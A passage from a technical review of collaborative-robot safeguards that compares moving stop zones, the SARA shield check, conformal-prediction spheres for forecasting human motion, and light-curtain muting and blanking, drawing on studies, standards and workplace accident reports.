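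Output rose by 9% on average across the two cells during the test period. Bajrami and colleagues call their figures indicative, since they come from only two cells, and confidentiality agreements kept them from publishing all the data. Workers who know a camera is recording the cell may also stay out of the field more than usual, which would raise output whatever the field's size.

Despite the gain, the researchers found no test customers beyond these two companies, and even these were hard to persuade, partly because they worried about data protection. Both were also reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed acceptance testing, because any change requires a new risk assessment.

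The 2025 survey of German robot installers mentioned earlier suggests the same thing. Bauernhansl, Huber and Kraus carried it out for two Fraunhofer institutes, and Bajrami and colleagues summarise it. In the survey, 75% said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve, 66% expected safety-relevant data to help with risk assessments, and only 32% thought it worthwhile to reassess a cell that was already running. Of the reported problems in putting such robots into use, 43.8% concerned the risk assessment, which respondents found slow and largely subjective. The survey records the opinions of people who would benefit from looser rules, so the 75% figure doesn't measure how much the standards reduce output.

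Bajrami and colleagues recommend choosing the best field before a cell goes into service, when there is no approved concept to reopen. But their method needs recordings of the traffic around a working cell, and they found that traffic differed noticeably between similar cells. A plant could perhaps film the area before installing the robot, though people may take different routes once it is there.

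### Zones that move with the arm

The zone around a moving robot arm can be smaller whenever the arm could stop quickly. *Enhancing fluency and productivity in human-robot collaboration* (Scalera, Giusti and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways of sizing such zones. In all three, the robot keeps its planned speed until a person reaches the zone, then stops. The results are often relevant to graded slowing, but they measure the benefit of a smaller stop zone.

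The static method always assumes the worst-case stopping time of 0.40 seconds. This puts a zone of 1.583 m around every part of an arm that reaches only 0.855 m, so the robot can't move while somebody is within its reach. A simpler method with a moving zone tries up to ten preset stopping times and uses the first that the motors can manage. The proposed method calculates the shortest possible stop and counts only the arm's speed towards the person. In simulations, its stopping time averaged 0.10 seconds and the zones shrank to about 0.3 m.

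| Test | No person present | Optimised moving zones | Simpler moving zones | Static zones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test on a real robot | 30 s | 37.8 s | 51.5 s | 96.3 s |
| Average of 100 simulations | 10 s | 12.1 s | 13.1 s | 29.2 s |

The best-known results come from the single robot test, where the task took 26.5% less time than with the simpler moving zones and 60.8% less than with static ones. In the simulations, it took 59% less time than with static zones but only 8% less than with the simpler moving zones.

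Scalera, Lozer and colleagues later had 27 volunteers walk in and out of the robot's workspace (*An experimental evaluation of robot-stopping approaches for improving fluency in collaborative robotics*, 2024). Compared with static zones, the optimised method cut task time by 60.7% and the simpler one by 53.0%, so the optimised method took about 16% less time than the simpler one. The large gain over static zones therefore seems reliable, while the 26.5% looks like a favourable case.

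The optimised robot also stopped more often in the simulations, 5.9 times on average compared with exactly 3 under static zones. It lost less time because its stops were much shorter. Workers might still find the more frequent stops more irritating.

Kim and colleagues tested a moving stop zone with data from their factory in South Korea. They recorded the robot and the people around it while it made 10 of the motors, then replayed the recording with different safeguards. The baseline was a robot that never slowed or stopped for anyone:

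| Safeguard | Increase in production time |
|---|---|
| Slow zone and stop zone, as used in the factory | 9% |
| Stop zone that moves with the arms | 11% |
| Hard stop for anything within 0.2 m of the table | 23% |

The moving zone therefore causes the 11% loss, which is less than half the loss from the hard stop. The estimate for the factory zones is consistent with the run in which the robot made 108 motors without a fence, since each motor took about 8% longer than in the undisturbed cycle.

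The moving zone did slightly worse than the fixed ones, but the two setups probably didn't offer the same protection. The moving zone had to leave enough distance for a full stop. The fixed stop zone covered the active workspace, and the robot relied on reduced speed just outside it. Kim and colleagues expect moving zones to be more useful on robots with a larger workspace.

A replay also can't show how people would have reacted. A worker who sees the robot stop every time she leans in might hurry, or wait until it finishes a motor. Ten motors are also only about half an hour of production.

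### Why laboratory gains are larger

These studies report their results in different ways, so the next table converts them all to percentage increases in output. For example, a task that takes half as long gives 100% more output.

| Study | Old safeguard | New safeguard | Extra output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bajrami and colleagues, two production cells | Existing fixed field | Field fitted to observed traffic | 9% |
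| Kim and colleagues, replayed factory data | Hard stop near the table | Slow zone and stop zone | 13% |
| Kim and colleagues, replayed factory data | Hard stop near the table | Moving stop zone | 11% |
| Pippera Badguna and colleagues, laboratory | Stop for anyone in view | Three zones | 8% |
| Scalera and colleagues, one laboratory test | Simpler moving zones | Optimised moving zones | 36% |
| Scalera and colleagues, one laboratory test | Static zones | Optimised moving zones | 155% |

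Much of the difference comes from how often somebody is near the robot. If the old safeguard keeps the robot idle for a share p of the time, removing every stop can raise output by at most p/(1 − p). In Scalera and colleagues' simulations, a person circled the robot continuously and static zones kept it idle 60.6% of the time, so output could have risen by up to 154%. In the Korean factory, the hard stop took up about 19% of production time, which limits the possible gain to 23%. If people are near a robot for only 5% of the shift, even a perfect scaling law can't add much more than 5%.

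The gain depends just as much on the safeguard being replaced. Static zones that stop a robot whenever a person is within its reach are easy to improve on, but the two German cells already slowed their robots gradually, which left less to gain. Bajrami and colleagues also changed only the size of the field, not the robot's controller, and they give this as one reason their gain was smaller than Scalera's.

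Sensing is also easier in a laboratory than in a factory. Scalera and colleagues' simulations used the person's exact position and assumed a reaction time of 5 milliseconds, in which someone walks 8 millimetres. The camera in the test with volunteers checked only 20 times a second, and a person can walk 8 centimetres between checks. A factory system also needs safety-rated sensors and has to allow for people half hidden behind a fixture. Slower checks and these factory requirements all make the zones larger.

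Finally, a laboratory robot can often choose its next task. In *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (Faroni, Spanò and colleagues, 2025), a robot filled four boxes while a worker moved around them. When the boxes were chosen at random, stepped scaling held the robot to an average of 60% of its normal speed. With the same safety function, but with software choosing the boxes predicted to cause the least slowing, the average rose to 74% and the time per task fell from 24.7 to 18.6 seconds. A robot that has to put every part into the same welding fixture can't use this method.

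## Can predicting human movement shorten the distance safely?

In the earlier example, more than half of the 1.40 m between the worker and the arm allowed for her walking straight at it, which she usually doesn't do. A robot that could forecast her movements for the next half second could come closer and slow down less often. But the distance protects her when she does something unexpected, so a forecast helps with safety only if engineers know how wrong it can be.

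### Full speed in any direction

Without a forecast, the safety layer has to assume that every part of her body can move at full speed in any direction until the arm stops. Her hand could then be anywhere in a sphere around its last measured position. The sphere's radius is the measurement error plus her speed multiplied by the time. At 1.6 m/s, with an error of 5 cm:

| Time until the arm stops | Radius | Volume to keep clear |
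|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.21 m | 0.04 m³ |
| 0.2 s | 0.37 m | 0.21 m³ |
| 0.4 s | 0.69 m | 1.38 m³ |
| 0.8 s | 1.33 m | 9.85 m³ |

Doubling the time from 0.4 to 0.8 seconds makes the volume seven times larger, because the sphere grows in all three dimensions. A forecast therefore helps much less with a robot that stops quickly than with a heavy one.

Hands rarely move at the usual assumed speed of 1.6 m/s. Busellato, Cunico and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, recorded hand movements over a desk and found an average speed of 0.17 m/s, about a tenth of that assumption. They also recorded a maximum of 7.4 m/s, so the assumed speed is too low for the fastest movements, though some of that maximum may be sensor error.

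### How SARA shield checks each motion

A robot can save a lot of output before anyone adds a forecast. SARA shield, which *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* describes, is software from the Technical University of Munich that sits between the planner and the motors. On the researchers' robot it repeated these steps about 167 times a second:

1. Take the next small piece of motion that the planner has commanded.
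2. Append a braking motion that stops the arm along the same path.
3. Calculate the space that the arm could occupy during both, and the space that each part of the person's body could reach in the same time.
4. If the two spaces don't meet, carry out the piece of motion and keep the braking motion in reserve.
5. If they do meet, discard the new motion and carry out the braking motion from the last check that passed.

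Suppose the next piece of motion plus braking takes 0.2 seconds and would bring the gripper as close as 0.45 m to where the worker's hand is now. Her hand can move up to 0.37 m in that time, so the check passes. If the following piece would bring the gripper as close as 0.35 m, the check fails and the arm brakes.

The arm starts at rest, which is safe, and moves only when a check has shown that it can still stop in time, so it always has a verified way to stop. The check works for a fixed program or a learned planner because it covers the motion itself. It assumes that the sensors' error and delay stay within known limits, that the arm follows its commands closely, and that nobody moves towards it faster than 1.6 m/s.

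The researchers recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, in the workspace of a stopped robot. They then simulated how far a pick-and-place robot would have got along its path under different safeguards, compared with a robot that ignored people:

| Safeguard | Share of the path completed |
|---|---|
| Stop if any body part is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
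| Never move faster than 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the latest safe moment | 59.2% |
| SARA shield with harmless contact allowed | 92.6% |

The 59.2% comes from the five steps above, which use no forecast and allow no contact. The last row adds power and force limiting, with a lower energy limit where the arm could clamp a hand against the table. People stayed in the workspace throughout each three-minute recording, so the robot could almost never run with the fixed zone. On a real arm with people working around it, the last two figures were 55.9% and 93.7%.

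Where any contact is dangerous, as with the soldering iron, the robot would keep roughly the 59.2%, and a good forecast could recover part of the rest.

### How conformal prediction limits the error

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that draws a region around a forecast so that the region has a stated chance of containing the actual outcome. It works with any forecasting software because it needs only a record of the software's errors.

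Suppose a model forecasts where the worker's wrist will be in 0.2 seconds. Engineers hold back 19 recordings that they didn't use to train the model, run the forecast on each one and measure how far off it was. In centimetres, from smallest to largest, the errors are:

1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 11, **14**, 22

The engineers want a sphere that contains the wrist at least 90% of the time. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, give the standard rule, which is to take the k-th smallest error, where

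k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

N is the number of recordings and α is the permitted chance of a miss. Here k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th error is 14 cm, so the engineers draw a sphere with a radius of 14 cm around every new forecast.

The rule works if the new movement comes from the same source as the 19 recordings. Its error is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 errors are ranked by size, and in 18 of those places it is no larger than 14 cm.

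For 95%, the engineers would need the 19th error, 22 cm. For 99%, they would need a 20th, which doesn't exist, so the sphere would have to be infinitely large. Because the method needs enough data to contain some rare errors, they need at least 99 recordings for 99% and at least 9,999 for 99.99%.

A single radius for every situation would be larger than necessary for a resting arm, which is easier to forecast than a swinging one. Many models estimate their own uncertainty, and engineers can divide each error by that estimate before ranking the results. Suppose the rule then gives a multiplier of 4. If the model estimates an error of about 2 cm for a resting arm and 6 cm for a swinging one, the spheres have radii of 8 cm and 24 cm.

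All of this depends on new movements resembling the recordings. In *SPARC*, Hossain, Teusch and Müller (2026) apply the method to human movement at the common 95% level. They point out that when new movements differ from the recordings, the method describes how accurate the forecasts have been but no longer guarantees anything. A 95% level would also be far too low for a safeguard that makes thousands of checks an hour.

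### Smaller spheres in SARA shield

Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, replaced the worst-case spheres in SARA shield with conformal ones. Cameras locate 13 of the person's joints, and a model uses the last two seconds of movement to forecast the next 0.4 seconds. The researchers calibrated each sphere at 99.99%. They compared several methods on Human3.6M, a public collection of indoor motion recordings:

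| How the sphere is sized | Median volume | Radius at that volume | Upper limit on dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, 2.0 m/s in any direction | 0.686 m³ | 0.55 m | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, separate error limit for each joint and moment | 0.090 m³ | 0.28 m | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, one error limit for the whole movement | 0.413 m³ | 0.46 m | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| The model's own uncertainty, not calibrated | 0.011 m³ | 0.14 m | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

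The conformal sets are 7.6 times smaller in volume than the worst-case ones. Their radius, which matters more for how close the robot can come, is roughly half as large, a typical reduction of about 27 cm.

The last row shows why the model's own uncertainty must be calibrated. Without calibration, the spheres are tiny, but the limit allows a dangerous failure every 62 hours.

Surprisingly little of the reduction in distance seems to come from predicting movement. The model's average error was 22 mm after 80 milliseconds and 69 mm after 400. A baseline quoted in the paper, which assumes that the person stays still, has errors of 24 mm and 88 mm, although it may cover a different set of joints. Most of the reduction probably comes from measuring how far people actually move in 0.4 seconds, which is usually much less than the 0.8 m assumed in the worst case.

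Computing time also uses up some of the 27 cm. The whole calculation took a median of 66 milliseconds on a fast PC, including about 50 milliseconds for forecasting and checking for unfamiliar inputs. By the earlier formula, those 50 milliseconds add 13 cm to the separation distance for an arm moving at 1 m/s.

### What the failure rate depends on

The limit of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, which the researchers give with 99.999% confidence, falls just inside performance level d. They multiplied three numbers to get it:

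- The shield makes 900,000 checks an hour, one every 4 milliseconds.
- In at most 1.3% of forecasts, at least one joint ends up outside its sphere.
- A failed forecast is dangerous only if the arm then hits the person. The researchers replayed the failed forecasts at 265 billion random positions around a simulated robot and counted four such collisions. Allowing for chance, this puts the risk at no more than about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ per failed forecast.

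The third number is so small mainly because the person is rarely in the robot's path. In the simulation, one person is always within 10 m of the robot but in its path for only 2.3 minutes an hour. If the risk rises in proportion to that time, the limit passes 10⁻⁶ at 2.4 minutes an hour. A worker who spent half of every hour in the robot's path would raise it to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is only level a. A planner that kept steering the arm towards people would also raise it.

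This is awkward because forecasts are most useful where people and robots work close together all day. Stopping the robot for only those 2.3 minutes would reduce output by about 4%.

The single error limit for the whole movement looks better for a safety function. By the same proportional estimate, it would stay within level d even if someone were in the robot's path for the full hour. But it saves only about 9 cm in the typical case, and its largest spheres are bigger than the worst-case ones.

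The data also come from only seven people. The researchers trained the model on five, calibrated it on a sixth and tested it on a seventh. The calibration didn't carry over perfectly to the seventh person, for whom 1.6 in 10,000 joint positions fell outside their spheres instead of the intended 1. The researchers also removed test movements faster than 2.0 m/s, because the worst-case model doesn't allow for them either, so the test data may not represent a worker who trips and throws out an arm. The 99.999% confidence accounts for chance variation in the sample, but not for the possibility that factory workers move differently from the people in the recordings.

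Thumm and colleagues say that the failure rate is necessary but not sufficient for level d. Their system has a single channel, so one hardware fault could disable it, and level d usually needs a design that tolerates such faults. The rate also excludes the hardware. The level's allowance has only 5 × 10⁻⁸ left for the cameras, the computer and the drives, and a single drive in the earlier example used four times that.

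The system also assumes that exactly one person is present, and it treats an empty picture as an unfamiliar input. Handling people who enter or leave the workspace remains future work, although that is when the safeguard has to act in most robot cells.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A forecasting model can fail badly on a picture unlike anything in its training data, such as a worker in a reflective coat bending behind a fixture. Thumm and colleagues added a monitor that detects such pictures. When it flags one, the software uses the pose it had already forecast for that moment, because the model needs 50 good poses in a row and a gap would block it for two seconds. The software accepts new forecasts again after three good pictures.

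The figure of 24% fewer interruptions comes from replaying the Human3.6M recordings, although the paper describes it as a result from real-world operation. In the replay, the share of moments when the software had too few good poses fell from 16.6% to 12.6%, while the average forecast error rose by 1.9%. The conformal guarantee doesn't strictly cover the filled-in poses, because the researchers didn't calibrate on them.

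About a quarter of the motion forecasts were still invalid. The software can use an older forecast for up to 0.4 seconds, after which the robot presumably has to stop. Those stops would be nuisance trips, so a forecast that shortens the distance could give workers a new reason to bypass the safeguard.

In a test with a real robot arm and one depth camera, the arm always stopped before the operator could reach it. The paper doesn't give the number of trials.

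### Forecasts for planning

A forecast can also save time without changing the safety function. Faroni and colleagues had a box-filling robot choose the tasks that would slow it least, and left its speed limits unchanged. Their software learns from about 90 minutes of operation how much the robot tends to slow down for each combination of robot task and human task, and it does not forecast the worker's position.

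In simulation, a task took 17.7 seconds when the software used a correct model, 18.7 and 19.3 seconds when it used models trained on the wrong safety settings, and 20.1 seconds when it made random choices. The wrong training added up to 1.6 seconds per task but could not have injured anyone, because the safeguard still slowed the robot whenever the worker was close.

Predicting the worker's movement mattered more here than with the spheres. In the real cell, choosing the box farthest from the worker's current position was no better than choosing at random, because she had often moved by the time the robot got there. When the robot had to fill all the boxes before anyone replaced them, it had fewer choices, and the saving from the learned forecast fell from 25% to 19%.

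For a cell that has to pass a safety assessment today, it is easier to use the forecast in the planner and run a worst-case check such as SARA shield underneath. The planner can then be as sophisticated as the engineers like.

Lopez, Aycard and colleagues (2026) rely more heavily on the forecast in *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction*. Their planner predicts where the person's hand will move and looks for a path around it, and every plan must end with the robot at rest. If the forecast is right, the robot stops before any collision. If it is wrong, the person depends on the arm's design, which the researchers say keeps the probability of serious injury in a collision to 5% at speeds of up to 2 m/s. They call this probability low, but a plant with one collision a month would expect a serious injury every 20 months.

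### Forecasts inside the safety function

If a forecast sets the robot's distance limit, a wrong forecast can directly injure someone. In the earlier example, a distance of 0.60 m was enough for a worker who stood still while the arm moved towards her at 1 m/s. If she suddenly walks towards it at 1.6 m/s and it starts braking 0.1 seconds later, the arm is still moving at 0.65 m/s when they collide.

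The controller in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) takes this kind of risk in exchange for a large gain in output. It calculates how close the person and the arm will get, assuming that the person's acceleration stays constant while the arm brakes. In a simulation with recorded human movements, the robot completed 789 laps of its path in 15,000 seconds, compared with 41 under a standard controller, which assumes that the person is always approaching at 1.6 m/s.

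Only part of that gain comes from the forecast. The new controller could also swerve around the person, and it reached only 93% of the points on its path, while the standard one reached all of them. In production, a missed point may mean a part dropped beside the fixture.

Parma and colleagues conclude that their method "mathematically guarantees safety", but in their test on a real arm, the robot sometimes moved towards the person when the calculated distance was already below the minimum. The person had moved in a way that the controller hadn't predicted, and the arm couldn't reverse fast enough. The researchers suggest a larger fixed margin, which would lose some of the output gained.

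Busellato and colleagues instead enlarge the margin when the forecast is uncertain. With a human operator, their robot still broke its distance limit 2 times per run on average, compared with 94 times for a controller with no forecast. These results come from three runs with one operator. The ranges that should have contained the hand 99% of the time contained it 97.6% of the time, so misses were more than twice as common as stated. The controller may also relax its limits when it can't satisfy them all, and it relaxes the forecast-based limit more readily when the forecast is uncertain. This keeps the robot moving, whereas a safety function would normally stop it.

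All of these systems forecast where people will go, whereas the learned monitor of Kim and colleagues detects only where they are.

### When people react to the robot

Calibration is also difficult because people respond to what the robot does. The Human3.6M recordings contain no robot. A worker beside an arm that no longer stops at 1.40 m may flinch, or learn to reach past it quickly. Her movements then differ from the recordings, and the spheres may be too small. Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, calls this an "endogenous distribution shift", meaning that the robot's safety behavior changes the data it is based on.

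Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues propose shrinking the distance gradually. The robot starts with a radius that is certainly large enough, such as 2 m. Engineers record how people behave around it, recalibrate, choose a smaller radius with an extra margin for how strongly people could react to the change, and repeat the process. The margin requires a known limit on people's reactions, which is much easier to assume in a simulation than to establish for a workforce. Each new radius would also be a new safety setting, and the two German plants in the field-size study were reluctant to change theirs even once.

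*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) avoids the repeated rounds by simulating how people would respond to each plan and recalculating the regions before the robot moves. The guarantee depends on how realistic the simulated people are. This paper covers robots moving through crowds, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested their method on a car with a pedestrian and on a quadcopter, so neither study shows how strongly a worker reacts to a robot arm.

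The SARA shield trials weakly suggest that a robot's motion can have only a modest effect on how people move. The robot completed about as much of its path among people who could see it moving as it did when replaying the movements of people recorded beside a stopped robot. But path completion measures output, which could stay the same even if the rare movements that fall outside a 99.99% sphere changed a great deal.

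## How can material pass a light curtain without letting people through?

A light curtain stops the robot when anything interrupts its beams, including the pallets the robot needs. If a pallet enters the cell every five minutes and each stop lasts 45 seconds, as in the earlier example of nuisance trips, the robot loses 72 minutes of an eight-hour shift. This lost time is a strong reason to bypass the curtain, so designers provide ways for material to pass without stopping the robot. Muting suspends the curtain for a few seconds while a load passes, and blanking makes the curtain ignore some of its beams.

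IEC 61496-1, last revised in 2020, sets the rules for building and testing light curtains and similar devices, and IEC 62046 sets the rules for using them on a machine. The International Electrotechnical Commission replaced the 2018 edition of IEC 62046 in July 2026, and the changes include updated muting requirements (IEC, 2026). Manufacturers' manuals often quote limits from older editions, so designers should check those limits against the new text.

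### Four sensors in a row

To mute the curtain at the right moment, the controls must recognise the pallet, usually with extra sensors along the conveyor.

In this invented example, each sensor is a single light beam across the conveyor. A1 and A2 are 0.5 m and 0.2 m outside the curtain, and B1 and B2 are 0.2 m and 0.5 m inside it. A load 1.2 m long arrives at 0.2 m/s. The order of events follows a controller manual on ManualsLib:

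| Time | Event | Light curtain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Front of the load reaches A1 | Active |
| 1.5 s | Front reaches A2 | Muting starts |
| 2.5 s | Front reaches the curtain | Muted |
| 3.5 s | Front reaches B1 | Muted |
| 5.0 s | Front reaches B2 | Muted |
| 6.0 s | Rear leaves A1 | Muted |
| 7.5 s | Rear leaves A2 | Muted |
| 8.5 s | Rear leaves the curtain | Muted |
| 9.5 s | Rear leaves B1, so only B2 still detects the load | Active again |

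The inner sensors have to detect the load before the outer ones lose it, so the load must be longer than the 1 m between A1 and B2, and a person isn't. If a worker breaks A1 with one leg and A2 with the other, muting starts, but her back leg will normally leave A1 before she reaches the inner sensors. *Additional signal sequence diagrams*, from the safety controller maker Phoenix Contact, treats this as an error in a similar arrangement, so muting ends at once and the machine stops. The sensors would still treat a worker pushing a long trolley as a pallet, because they measure only length and order.

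The controls can also check timing. The load takes 1.5 seconds to get from A1 to A2, so a limit of 2 seconds would accept it and reject two unrelated objects that block the sensors half a minute apart.

ABB's *AC500-S safety user manual* quotes the basic conditions for muting from the 2012 edition of IEC 61496-1. Muting needs at least two independent, hard-wired signals in the correct order or with the correct timing, and conflicting signals must not start it. It also can't start once the curtain has stopped the machine. Otherwise, someone who had just tripped the curtain could cancel the stop by blocking the muting sensors.

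### Two crossed beams

Designers can save space by using two beams that cross the conveyor diagonally. Suppose the beams run at 45 degrees and cross inside the cell, 0.3 m behind the curtain. A load 0.8 m wide in the middle of the conveyor breaks both beams when its front is 0.4 m short of the crossing point. The front is then still 0.1 m outside the curtain, so muting starts just before the load reaches it.

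A person 0.5 m wide doesn't break both beams until she is 0.25 m from the crossing point and already 5 cm past the curtain. By then the curtain has stopped the robot and muting can't start. If the beams met outside the curtain, she could break both before reaching it and then walk in. IEC 62046 therefore classes crossed beams as unsuitable if they don't cross the curtain.

The margins here are only a few centimetres, and a load as narrow as a person would trip the curtain. The controls also check that the load breaks both beams at nearly the same time, so a pallet that arrives at an angle may cause a stop.

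For an opening used only for outgoing material, the standard shows two parallel beams. If both are inside the cell, an outgoing load reaches them before the curtain, while a person entering reaches the curtain first and stops the robot.

### How muting ends

Muting has to end automatically. According to older editions of the standards that ABB quotes, when it ends must not depend only on the curtain being clear. If it did, a worker who followed closely behind a pallet would keep the beams broken and so keep the curtain muted.

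A time limit on muting deals with loads that never leave the opening. Muting lasts 8 seconds in the example, so 10 seconds would be a sensible limit. But if pallets often wait in the opening because the robot isn't ready for them, this limit will keep stopping the robot, and somebody may raise it to ten minutes. That prevents the needless stops, but a stuck pallet can then leave the curtain muted for ten minutes.

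The pallet is better held outside the curtain until there is room for it. BGN, Germany's accident insurer for the food industry, says in its checklist *Zugang zu den Schutzbereichen von Palettierern* (2014) that a pallet must not stop in the curtain, because someone could get in through the gap beside the pallet. The 2026 edition of IEC 62046 also shows a time limit controlled by a signal from the conveyor.

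BGN's checklist requires the curtain to have a white lamp that lights up during muting. The lamp warns people that the curtain won't stop the machine for them. If it stays lit after the pallet has gone, something is wrong.

An override clears a load that gets stuck in the beams after a muting error. The curtain has stopped the machine, so muting can't start again, and the conveyor can't carry away a load that is blocking the curtain. Phoenix Contact describes a manual override, tied to the muting function, that lets someone run the machine until the opening is clear. Without one, the easiest way to free the load might be to bypass the curtain. But the override runs the machine without the curtain's protection, so the person using it needs a clear view of the opening. If loads get stuck every day, the plant should fix the sensors or the conveyor, because people will otherwise start using the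 override as a normal control.

### Blanking and the distance it costs

Fixed blanking ignores specific beams, such as those the conveyor's frame always blocks. Floating blanking ignores up to a set number of neighbouring beams anywhere in the curtain, so a cable or workpiece can move up and down without stopping the robot.

Floating blanking increases the size of the smallest object the curtain can reliably detect. Suppose a curtain detects any object at least 14 mm thick and its beams are 10 mm apart. If it ignores any two neighbouring beams, an object has to interrupt three beams to stop the robot, and only objects at least 34 mm thick are certain to do that. A finger can now pass through undetected, and a hand can get further in before it trips the curtain.

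The 2010 edition of ISO 13855 adds 8 × (d − 14) mm to the required distance between the curtain and the danger zone, where d is the thickness in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects (its detection capability). Raising d from 14 mm to 34 mm therefore adds 8 × 20 = 160 mm. If the robot takes 0.15 seconds to stop and a hand approaches at 2,000 mm/s, the required distance increases from 300 mm to 460 mm.

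The penalty appears to be the same in the current edition. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026) gives a new formula for detection capabilities between 40 and 55 mm, 12 × (d − 40) + 208. At 40 mm this comes to 208 mm, exactly what the old formula gives, so the two join without a step:

| Detection capability | Added for reaching through |
|---|---|
| 14 mm | 0 mm |
| 34 mm | 160 mm |
| 40 mm | 208 mm |
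| 55 mm | 388 mm |
| 70 mm | 850 mm |

The jump at the end comes from the standard's assumption about how much of the arm can get through undetected. At 55 mm, the curtain detects the upper arm, so only the forearm and hand can reach in, but at 70 mm a whole outstretched arm can.

This also shows the danger of leaving fixed blanking in place after the object it was set for is gone. While a machine frame fills the space left by five blanked beams, no hand can get through. If the plant removes the frame but leaves the beams blanked, the curtain from the example has a 64 mm hole, which calls for 850 mm of extra distance, yet it still works normally everywhere else. A curtain can guard against this by stopping the machine when light reaches the receiver of a beam that should be blocked.

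Some curtains blank beams automatically, and DGUV's *Unfallgefahr an Toren* (2021) describes how this can endanger people at a powered door. As the door closes, it interrupts the curtain's beams from top to bottom, and the controls switch them off one by one so that the door doesn't stop itself. When a mobile lift drives through, its sloping arm can interrupt the beams in the same order. The controls then switch off those beams too, and the door can close on the person in the lift's basket.

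DGUV knows of one such accident, which caused considerable property damage. The person's quick reaction and some luck limited the injuries. The order of the beams alone isn't enough to identify the object, so DGUV recommends that controls capable of it also check, for example, whether the door's motor is running or where the door is.

### A curtain that stayed off too long

On 16 March 2004 a palletiser crushed a 45-year-old operator to death at an ice cream factory in Massachusetts. The machine raised each empty pallet on a hoist and stacked ice cream on it, according to *Worker Killed when Caught Inside a Palletizer Hoist Area* (2007) by NIOSH, the U.S. institute for workplace safety research. Three sides had a fixed cage, and the fourth, where full pallets came out, had a light curtain.

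The curtain switched off when a full pallet was ready to leave and came back on only when sensors detected the next empty pallet in position. The sensors sometimes missed broken or crooked pallets. The hoist then stayed down, the curtain stayed off, and the operator's normal task was to walk in through the opening and straighten the pallet.

Nobody saw the accident, but the operator apparently went in to do this at about 1:30 a.m. The sensors then detected the pallet, and the hoist rose with him on it. The same signal switched the curtain back on, but by then he was presumably past the beams.

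The published account doesn't mention any bypass. The report calls the curtain "deactivated" rather than muted, but the controls suspended it automatically to let material out, and it stayed off long after the material had gone. Under BGN's rule, the curtain would have come back on once the full pallet was through. The company planned to install a second curtain so that one of the two would always be on. It also made a pole for straightening pallets from outside, so workers don't need to go in to do it.

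A fatal accident at a fertiliser factory in Western Australia involved neither muting nor blanking, but it shows a similar weakness. A worker inside the fence of a robot palletiser accidentally triggered a light sensor. According to WorkSafe WA's *Safety alert 06/2013* (2013), this made the arm move, and it crushed him against steel rollers. The sensor was presumably there to detect material, and it couldn't distinguish a person from material. Muting sensors have the same limitation, which is why the standard requires at least two of them and a check on their order or timing.

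*Garage door manufacturer fined $60,000*, from Queensland's Office of the Work Health and Safety Prosecutor, describes the other case. The company removed a broken scrap conveyor from a metal-forming machine, which left an open gap beside the light curtain. The conveyor had been blocking access there, much as a frame does behind blanked beams. In February 2023 a worker went around the curtain to clear scrap, and the machine crushed his hand and severed fingers.

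### Is muting better than the bypass it prevents?

The curtain in the example is muted for 8 seconds for each of 96 pallets, or 12.8 minutes a shift. The load is in the opening for 9.6 of those minutes. For the other 3.2, it is within 20 cm of the curtain, which leaves too little room for a person to slip in ahead of it or behind it. Permanently bypassing the curtain would leave the opening unprotected for all 480 minutes. Muting also saves nearly all of the 72 minutes of stops, which removes most of the daily reason to bypass the curtain.

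This comparison assumes that the load fills the opening. DGUV's *Ein- und Auslauföffnungen für Paletten* (2012) explains that while the curtain is muted, the pallet load has to keep people out. An empty pallet a few centimetres high can't do this, so DGUV considers ordinary muting unsuitable where low loads or empty pallets are common.

Narrow loads cause a similar problem. In an opening 1.2 m wide, a centred load 0.8 m wide leaves 200 mm on each side, but a load 0.5 m wide leaves 350 mm, enough for someone to walk in beside it. *Muting in practice* (von Pfeil, 2026) gives the IEC 62046 limit for this gap as 200 mm. The older German guidance allows 230 mm, which is easy to check on site because it is roughly the span of a man's spread hand.

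Muting can also shift the motive for bypass from the operator to whoever sets up the sensors. Von Pfeil, the safety director at the sensor maker Leuze, writes that plants sometimes knowingly accept risky compromises to keep the process stable. For example, muting sensors don't give a steady signal for wire-mesh containers because light passes through the holes, so some plants let the pallet underneath trigger the muting instead. This isn't permitted, because anyone could then switch off the curtain with an empty pallet. Leuze has an interest in pointing out the faults of muting because it sells alternatives, but DGUV raised the problem of empty pallets years earlier.

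Such a gap could be harder to find than a bypass. An inspector may notice a disconnected curtain, but a badly muted one still has power and stops the robot when the inspector puts an arm through it. Timing the muting lamp would be a useful check. If the load takes 6 seconds to pass and the lamp stays on for 40, something is wrong with the sensors or the settings.

Muting also helps only if material is what trips the curtain. In the Quebec trial, people bypassed the light curtain on the bag-wrapping machine during normal wrapping but not during cleaning or maintenance, which suggests that the production work gave them the motive. But the assessor in *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* marked that workers had to reach into the danger zone repeatedly, and a working muting system would still stop the machine each time they did.

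Muting is clearly better than a permanent bypass if loads are large and regular and the muting ends once the load has passed. The Massachusetts accident shows what can happen when muting continues after that, but a few accident reports can't show how often that happens. For mixed loads, a plant needs a safeguard that responds to the size of each load.

### Fitting the opening to the load

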